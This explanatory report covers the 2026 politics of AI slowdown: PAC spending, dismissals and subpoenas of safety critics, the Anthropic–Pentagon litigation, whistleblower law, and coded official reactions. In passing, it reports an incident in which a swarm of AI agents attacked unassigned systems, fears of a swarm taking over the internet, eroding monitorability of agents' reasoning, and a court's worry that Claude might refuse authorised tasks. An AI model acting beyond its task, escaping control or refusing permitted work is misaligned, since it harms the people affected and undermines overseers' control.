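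Neither network represents critics of the race very well, because both promote AI and rely largely on technology money. Other technology donors gave far more. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million in total, mainly to Republicans (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*), and Musk spent more than $445 million. Much of that money had little to do with AI.

### Alex Bores

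The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who wrote the state's AI regulation law. In June 2026 he lost a Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. The networks spent $21.3 million on the contest, according to Sledge's analysis of federal records. WYSU (2026) puts spending by all AI and technology groups at more than $29 million. Fortune (2026) reports a total of $27 million, with $19 million spent for Bores and $8 million against him.

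Bores lost even though his supporters in the industry spent more than twice as much as his opponents, so the result is poor evidence that money kept a supporter of AI regulation out of Congress. The winner, Micah Lasher, said he would not take his cues from either company on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

The money may still have worked as a threat. An early snapshot in the Citation Needed database shows that Leading the Future's network had spent about $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans. It spent about that much against Bores, so almost all of its negative spending at that stage seems to have targeted the legislator who wrote one state law. Another legislator considering a similar law could take this as a warning, but the filings cannot show whether anyone dropped a bill.

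The campaign also hurt its backers. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was.

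### The November results

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Midterm spending | More than $63 million (own figure) | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41 |

Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when NDTV Profit published these results. The spending figures do not come from filings, which show a lower total for Leading the Future. A later entry in the Citation Needed database lists $37.3 million in independent expenditures by the group's network. The higher estimate may include state races and spending in the final days.

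Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so comparing its success rate of 85 per cent with Public First's 59 per cent can be misleading. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group with a similar strategy, won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only ten of 18 competitive ones. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

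Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws, both won seats in Congress with help from Public First. Their victories make it harder to argue that the industry can keep such people out. But Democrats did very well in the election, and both men might have won without the money. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* notes that several Republicans supported by Public First were defeated.

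Political spending did not always win agreement. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, another major beneficiary, has called for federal guardrails.

A donor needs fewer political allies to block a law than to pass one. An AI bill must pass the House and the Senate and avoid a presidential veto, so opponents have several chances to stop or weaken it. After the election, a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

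## Employment, legal and court records: what happens to employees, nonprofits and companies

Employment disputes and lawsuits are better evidence of how people are penalized for giving warnings than campaign filings and guest lists, which contain little information about this. In a dispute or lawsuit, someone usually has to give a reason for the penalty and may have to defend it in court. Like the famous historical cases, though, these records make conflict look more common than it is, because an employee whose manager listened has no reason to sue.

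### What happened to people who exposed fraud

The nearest thing to a base rate for AI employees comes from research on corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept the 501 against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed suits that judges had dismissed, settlements below $3 million and several special categories, which left 230. They dropped another 14 in which the company had probably settled only to avoid bad publicity. For each of the remaining 216 cases, they found about 800 news articles and used them to identify who had first exposed the problem.

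Employees exposed 17 per cent of the cases, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator. In 45 per cent of the employee cases, the person stayed anonymous. Among those who gave their names, 82 per cent said the company had fired them, pressured them to quit or significantly changed their responsibilities.

The 82 per cent figure is based on the allegations of a group of at most about 20 people. People who lose their jobs have less reason to stay anonymous. If none of the anonymous employees suffered a penalty, the rate for the whole group would be about 45 per cent. But the sample includes only frauds that became public, so it leaves out anyone whose employer successfully silenced them.

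Fraud is also illegal, whereas critics of the race often object to things companies are allowed to do. American law rewards some people who expose fraud against the government, and those in the sample who won such cases collected $46.7 million on average. In health care, where these cases are more common, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. No similar reward exists for warning that a company is moving too fast. The study is a good reason to take claims of retaliation seriously, but it cannot show how likely a particular AI employee's claim is to be true.

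### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it. Employees who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and the agreement barred signatories from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that spring because he no longer trusted OpenAI to handle AGI responsibly, refused to sign. He said the equity he risked losing was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

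Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents with similar terms and his signature. This made his account harder to believe, though it doesn't prove that he read every clause. OpenAI soon dropped the terms and told former employees that it would not enforce them.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI ever carried out the threat. It may not have needed to, because employees who signed and stayed quiet gave it nothing to enforce. The documents show that the company created conditions that could deter people from speaking, but not how many would otherwise have spoken.

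The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of whom signed anonymously, published a letter claiming a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish employees who went public after other routes had failed. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. OpenAI replied that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

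OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. He said he had sent three outside researchers a document about future safety and security measures for comments, after removing a sensitive detail. He also said that managers had warned him earlier for sending board members a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that it fired him for raising security concerns. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, so if he was right that his concerns led to his dismissal, the company's hostility was not limited to critics of the race.

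### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. All three worked on AI safety, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. On 8 October they published a letter to the company's safety leadership and described their dismissals on X. The table summarises their accounts, drawn mainly from KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

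| Employee | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | What he told METR, and which rule it broke |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He never shared the company's intellectual property | Whether he shared anything confidential |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She had needed access for earlier work and could not get IT to remove it | Whether she had a legitimate reason to use it |

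In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak wrote that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. He believes OpenAI fired him because he had spent months warning colleagues that it was becoming harder to monitor what AI agents were thinking. Balesni called the company's explanation a pretext and thought OpenAI had punished the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to the Associated Press (2026).

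OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The company published no evidence, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. This policy is normal and can protect dismissed employees, but these three had asked for the details.

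Of the three, only Wang had a clear public connection to the argument about racing. She coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI work so that safety research could catch up. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies used the term in a July letter calling for such a slowdown. If OpenAI were punishing people for that opinion, other signatories on its staff should also have been at risk. Recording which of those signatories left, and why, would allow a fairer test than these three cases.

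The timing fits both accounts. METR published its detailed report in late August, and the dismissals came about a month later. OpenAI could have been angry about the report, or its close cooperation with METR could have led it to check how employees were sharing information. Altman had promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators more access, and OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in the employees' letter, but it could still have resented the employees for making them.

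The most useful comparison would be with employees who handled information the same way but had not raised concerns. OpenAI says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety groups, but it has not said what Korbak and Balesni did differently. Wang's case depends on whether other people with leftover access to an executive's inbox kept their jobs after using it. Retaliation is plausible in all three cases, but the evidence does not establish it.

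The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Employees who do not know what contact is allowed may avoid outside researchers altogether. The three dismissed employees said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They were well placed to hear this but also had an interest in saying it. Jacob Coxon, the engineer who left Anthropic in September, resigned, so his departure raises no similar question about his employer's motive.

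### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas were part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop it from becoming a more conventional business. OpenAI suggested that the groups had connections to Musk. The groups said the demands were far too broad and looked like intimidation.

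Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said a sheriff's deputy delivered his subpoena while he was having dinner at home. It covered Musk, but also Encode's communications on SB 53, a California AI safety bill the group was supporting. The Midas Project, a watchdog with a tiny staff, said OpenAI wanted to know about its funding and everyone it had talked to about the company's restructuring.

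OpenAI had a reason to ask about Musk. He owned a competing AI company, Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case, and years earlier he had given money to the Future of Life Institute, another recipient of OpenAI's requests. If a competitor had secretly funded criticism of OpenAI, that would have been relevant to the lawsuit. But this explains questions about Musk and funding much better than it explains a request for messages about a state bill.

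Most of the criticism was also about OpenAI rather than the race. The San Francisco Foundation, for example, objected to what might happen to the charitable assets OpenAI had built up as a nonprofit. The Future of Life Institute is the clearest critic of the race among the recipients, and its past funding from Musk gives OpenAI a better reason to question it than OpenAI has for most of the others.

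Answering a subpoena can be expensive for a small organisation even if it has nothing to hide, because it needs a lawyer and its staff have to search through years of messages. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, said that because of the dispute with OpenAI, insurers refused to cover his group against lawsuits over its publications. He suggested that making a group uninsurable could restrict its speech as effectively as intimidation. Since insurers made these decisions, the refusals are evidence of the subpoena's effect but not of its purpose.

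Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also criticised the tactic, writing publicly that it did not seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so. According to Calvin, Encode objected to the demand and did not hand over its private communications.

When judges rule on a company's demand for a critic's documents, they usually consider whether the documents are relevant and how much trouble it would be to produce them, not whether the company meant to silence the critic. Federal courts in California also give some protection to a campaign group's internal discussions, because disclosure can discourage people from joining. A company could therefore win an order for documents even if it hoped to frighten a critic, or be refused one because an honest request was excessive.

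### The Pentagon's penalties for Anthropic

The best-documented case is a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over using the company's AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal weapons that act without human control. Anthropic was a willing military supplier, and the dispute was not about the race as such. It is still useful evidence because the government imposed penalties after public criticism, and judges then examined the government's reasons.

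Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the events in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military had always prohibited the two uses. The Pentagon nevertheless gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing, and argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible.

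The Pentagon raised the serious objection that a private supplier, unlike military commanders, does not answer to elected leaders. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but argued that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for operations.

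On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree and said he would otherwise declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs".

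Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal", ordered the designation and told military contractors to stop all business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. His response combined an attack on the company's loyalty with a severe economic penalty. By September, Anthropic was still the only American company to have received the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

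Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws.

| | Federal trial court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington DC |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Early ruling | 26 March: temporarily blocked the penalties | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2-1 |
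| Free-speech claim | Accepted | Rejected |
| Next step | Government appeal open in October | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

To prove retaliation in California, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the penalties would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the penalties. The government then had to show that it would have imposed the same penalties anyway, not just that it could have.

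Lin found strong evidence of motive in the government's own documents. In a four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic's risk had increased partly because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were very close to a deal. Agencies were also discussing cooperation with Anthropic on its Mythos model that spring. Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear that the company was a saboteur.

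The government argued that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that officials acted only when it refused their contract terms. Officials had also kept negotiating after its public statements. Lin replied that the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years, and that nobody raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. She thought officials were prepared to make a quiet deal after publicly punishing the company.

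Lin's reasoning is most persuasive on the ban covering contractors' unrelated business, because that ban did nothing to protect military software. It is less persuasive on the Pentagon's wish to stop using Claude, and she agreed that the department could choose another supplier. The ideal comparison would be a company that had refused the same terms without speaking publicly, but none exists. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers had never raised the concerns Anthropic did.

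The appeals court in Washington focused on Anthropic's control over Claude. Its April order said that a refusal by Anthropic had prompted the supply-chain risk designation, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised tasks. He had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

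Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority pointed to Anthropic's role in training the model, its theoretical ability to supply updates, and past refusals. The law firm notes that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. Lin had considered a similar complaint about refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and she found no evidence that Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously. In Washington, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a risk.

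The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but other federal agencies may still buy it. Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably hear the case. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

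Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that a Trump-aligned think tank supported the Pentagon and argued against a rehearing by citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI. A company that warns about its technology may therefore give officials a reason to treat its products as a threat. If courts accept the think tank's argument, companies will have an incentive to say less about risks.

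Anthropic estimated that the full penalties could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. In a brief supporting the company, 38 people working in AI said the government's actions discouraged professional debate. Trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. These predictions came from people who wanted Anthropic to win, and none of them measured how many people went silent. The government pointed out that Anthropic was still speaking freely and had become more valuable. Lin answered that the company's success did not show the penalties were harmless, because her temporary order had restored the conditions that existed before them.

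### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has also demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had confirmed sending subpoenas in an investigation it began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported that the commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

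Nobody has established a retaliatory motive. The Hugging Face incident gave a consumer regulator an ordinary reason to investigate OpenAI, and possibly to check its competitors. The executives called for slower development in September, so their calls probably did not cause an investigation that began in the summer. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began earlier, so a political motive is possible in its case. But OpenAI also received a subpoena, even though its president had given $25 million to Trump's side. An internal memo linking the inquiry to a company's public statements would be much stronger evidence than the subpoenas alone.

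### Would the law protect a warning about racing?

Anthropic could rely on the constitutional right to free speech because its opponent was the government. That right does not stop a private company from firing an employee, so Korbak, Balesni and Wang would need a different law to protect them.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees of companies that train very large AI models if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A warning qualifies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risks include a model evading its developer's control in an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

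The employee must take the warning to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If the employee shows that the warning contributed to the company penalizing them, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so anyway. Korbak's internal warnings about monitoring might qualify if they described a serious enough danger. His conversations with METR probably would not, because an outside evaluator is not one of the listed recipients.

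The European Union protects workers who report breaches of EU law, and from August 2026 this protection also covers breaches of its AI Act. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. EU law can also protect someone who reports a breach publicly, for instance when there is an imminent danger. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, so the law may protect an employee who reports skipped tests, but it does not protect one who says only that the company should leave the race.

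In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would cover failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if no law was broken. It would protect warnings to managers, regulators and Congress, and would prevent companies from removing that protection through employment contracts.

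Suppose an engineer believes that competition is making AI dangerous. The answer depends on what the engineer says and who hears it.

| Warning | SB 53 | EU law | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We should not be racing," in a newspaper | No | No | No |
| "We should not be racing," to a regulator | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| Managers cut tests to beat a rival, and the model could cause mass deaths, to a regulator | Yes, if the engineer's job covers such risks | Yes, if the cuts appear to breach the AI Act | Probably |
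| The same facts, in a newspaper | No | Possibly | No |

These laws mostly protect people who report evidence of a particular danger, while critics of the race usually make a general argument about incentives. A critic can sometimes turn that argument into a report of a particular danger by explaining what competition has led their employer to do. But many good arguments against racing are about what several companies or governments will do together, even if each is careful, and no single employer's conduct would prove them.

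Older California law prohibits employers from controlling their employees' political activities or threatening to dismiss them over those activities. This would probably cover campaigning for a law to slow AI. It would not excuse an employee who disclosed confidential documents, and an employer could still claim another reason for the dismissal.

Stronger legal protections may not be enough to get people to speak out. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower protections Congress passed in 2002, after the Enron scandal, affected how often employees exposed fraud.

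## Public statements: how officials and executives answered calls to slow AI, 2023-2026

Most people who call for slower AI development get a public answer in a speech, an interview or a social media post, and few end up in court. The public answers have names and dates, so anyone can check who said what and in which order. They are weaker evidence of what the speakers believe than private records are.

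The answers since 2023 fall into six kinds:

| Kind of answer | What the speaker claims | What would make it a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is unreal | The harm will not happen | Reasons, and not just a label such as "hoax" |
| The speaker profits | The critic gains from the warning | Proof of the gain, where listeners have to rely on the critic's word |
| The speaker is disloyal | The critic serves a rival or betrays the country | Evidence of money, instructions or contacts |
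| The rival will win | Slowing down gives China the lead | An estimate of what China would do if both countries slowed |
| Act alone if you are worried | The critic's company can stop without help | A reason to think that one company's restraint would reduce the danger |
| Partial agreement | The critic is right about something | A change in conduct that matches what the speaker accepted |

Accusing a speaker of profiting is a motive attack, and accusing them of disloyalty is a loyalty attack. The other four kinds can be serious arguments or dismissals, depending on the reasons given.

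### Early answers, 2023-2025

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Sam Altman agreed that caution was important but said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, opposed a pause because he thought it would benefit China.

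Three years later, Dario Amodei explained his own objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a substantive reply to the letter, but governments could have used a pause to build the means of inspection that they still lacked in 2026.

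At the Paris summit in February 2025, JD Vance suggested that when a large established company requests safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. The AI Action Plan that David Sacks co-signed that July cites Vance's speech and calls the AI race "America's to win", according to a copy posted by the blogger Ernest Chiang.

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of what Vance had suspected more generally. After Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the systems his company was building, Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei pointed out that SB 53, the California safety law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

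### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. The 1,171 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country faced pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among those who signed.

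OpenAI and Anthropic were fairly welcoming when employees at the biggest AI companies called for a slowdown. OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to government-led work, while Anthropic said it was "glad to see broad agreement" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Meta declined to comment. On X, however, OpenAI put the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (quoted in The Business Times, *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*).

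Google's reply fits none of the six kinds. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the company said it was committed to developing AI safely to benefit society. Google did not mention pace, the only thing the employees had asked about.

The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter wanted governments to prepare the means of slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi complained in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that many opponents ignored this difference. CNN's sympathetic coverage also blurred it by describing employees in its headline as "calling for a slowdown", so an official who rejected the request after reading only the headline would have misunderstood it.

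### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", according to the Associated Press report in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). He also suggested pacing agreements between rival laboratories or a temporary ban on some capability advances, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

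Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems do what people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. On Wednesday Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

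Reporters soon asked what Coxon had gained and what he had seen. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had been at Anthropic for four months, and that employees had to stay for six before they owned any of their shares. He therefore had no stake in a higher company valuation, which makes it harder to call his warning a marketing stunt.

Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried about what the pressure to win would lead companies to do. His testimony is therefore useful evidence of what researchers privately fear, but not that Anthropic had compromised safety. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) described what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", although those years covered both companies. Readers who later learned about the four months could have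 blamed Coxon for the headline's mistake.

### Amodei's essay and the weekend of 12 September

Amodei published his essay that Saturday. He argued for slowing the improvement of AI models because AI was increasingly able to help build its successors, and because in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of AI agents had attacked systems nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a stronger swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

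Amodei proposed three steps, which did not include a halt to training models. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic committed to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

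Rivals responded within hours to Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's three-step plan to slow AI. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, which notes that neither he nor Sam Altman endorsed the full plan. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk also said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk's approach would still allow laboratories to race in private.

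On Sunday Donald Trump told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that "negative forces" were warning of dangers that would not happen. He did not say who they were. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, told CNN that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States, and that he wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer. NPR reported both responses in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), carried by WYSO.

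Sacks told Altman and Amodei to go ahead if they wanted to slow down, and said he would support the decision. He conceded that he could not see what they saw in their laboratories. But he accused them of pretending to be purely altruistic when they feared lawsuits over cyberattacks carried out with their products.

### From the "hoax" posts to Huang's interview

Trump went much further in posts on 14 September, quoted in The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026). He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He told traitors and leakers to beware, and predicted that people would soon learn the critics were working for others who did not have America's "best interests" at heart.

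Trump also wrote that his administration had already stopped Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. In June it blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Trump cited his power to control AI on the same day that he dismissed its danger, which is consistent only if he thought that AI could cause serious harm but not extinction.

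Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles that day when Trump called. Huang put the president on speaker for about five minutes, and hundreds of people heard Trump say that robots would not take over the world and that slowing down could help China. Huang told Trump he was right. But Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi* reports that Huang also praised Coxon's courage and said laboratories could pause their own work if they felt they were losing control of it.

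Also on Monday, Vance said it felt a little weird that AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and called the request "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*. But by Wednesday he was telling the All-In podcast's hosts that everyone he knew considered Amodei earnest, and that Amodei's concern was "not about regulatory capture", according to The Tribune's *Don't build "Frankenstein" and then ask for government regulation*. He still thought companies that feared their own creations should stop building them. He also complained that businesses could not get the tools to defend themselves against the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models.

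In a CBS interview for broadcast on 20 September, Huang put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, presents this as a hardening of his position. But the two statements are compatible, because a person can think AI will not end the world by 2030 and still want a laboratory to stop if it loses control of a system. In CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, Huang also said companies should never release unsafe products.

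### The White House accord and the November plan

Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). In response, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Trump unserious about the risks.

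The outside auditors resemble the evaluators in Amodei's first step. The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a statement that it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law later. Amodei's main request was to limit the pace of development, but none of the four controls does this. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

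Despite the threats, Amodei signed an agreement with the president at the White House two weeks after the "Traitors" post. He got part of his least controversial request, and the government did not have to accept that development should slow down.

In November, Amodei (2026) asked Congress for further measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The law would also let the government block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

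Sacks said in September that Amodei's call for a slowdown smacked of "regulatory capture", The Straits Times reported. He had said much the same of Anthropic in October 2025. The November plan included specific limits, which others could check for favouritism towards Anthropic.

### Eight answers, coded

Researchers who study public statements often have two people separately sort, or "code", the statements into categories, then measure how often the two agree. The table gives codes for eight answers from September 2026. The main code is the category that best fits the quoted words, and the alternative is another category that a careful coder could defend.

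| Speaker and date | Words | Main code | Alternative | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 12 September | "pace the frontier" | Partial agreement | None | Outlook India |
| Trump, 13 September | "whoever wins AI, wins" | Rival will win | Danger unreal | WYSO |
| Johnson, 13 September | "we will lose the race to China" | Rival will win | Partial agreement | WYSO |
| Sacks, 13 September | "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" | Act alone | Speaker profits | WYSO |
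| Trump, 14 September | "is a HOAX" | Danger unreal | None | The Western Journal |
| Trump, 14 September | "Traitors, and Leakers, BEWARE!" | Speaker disloyal | Rival will win | The Western Journal |
| Vance, by 16 September | "If you're building Frankenstein, stop" | Act alone | Partial agreement | The Tribune |
| Huang, 20 September | "as fast as we can irrespective of anybody else" | Danger unreal | Partial agreement | CBS News |

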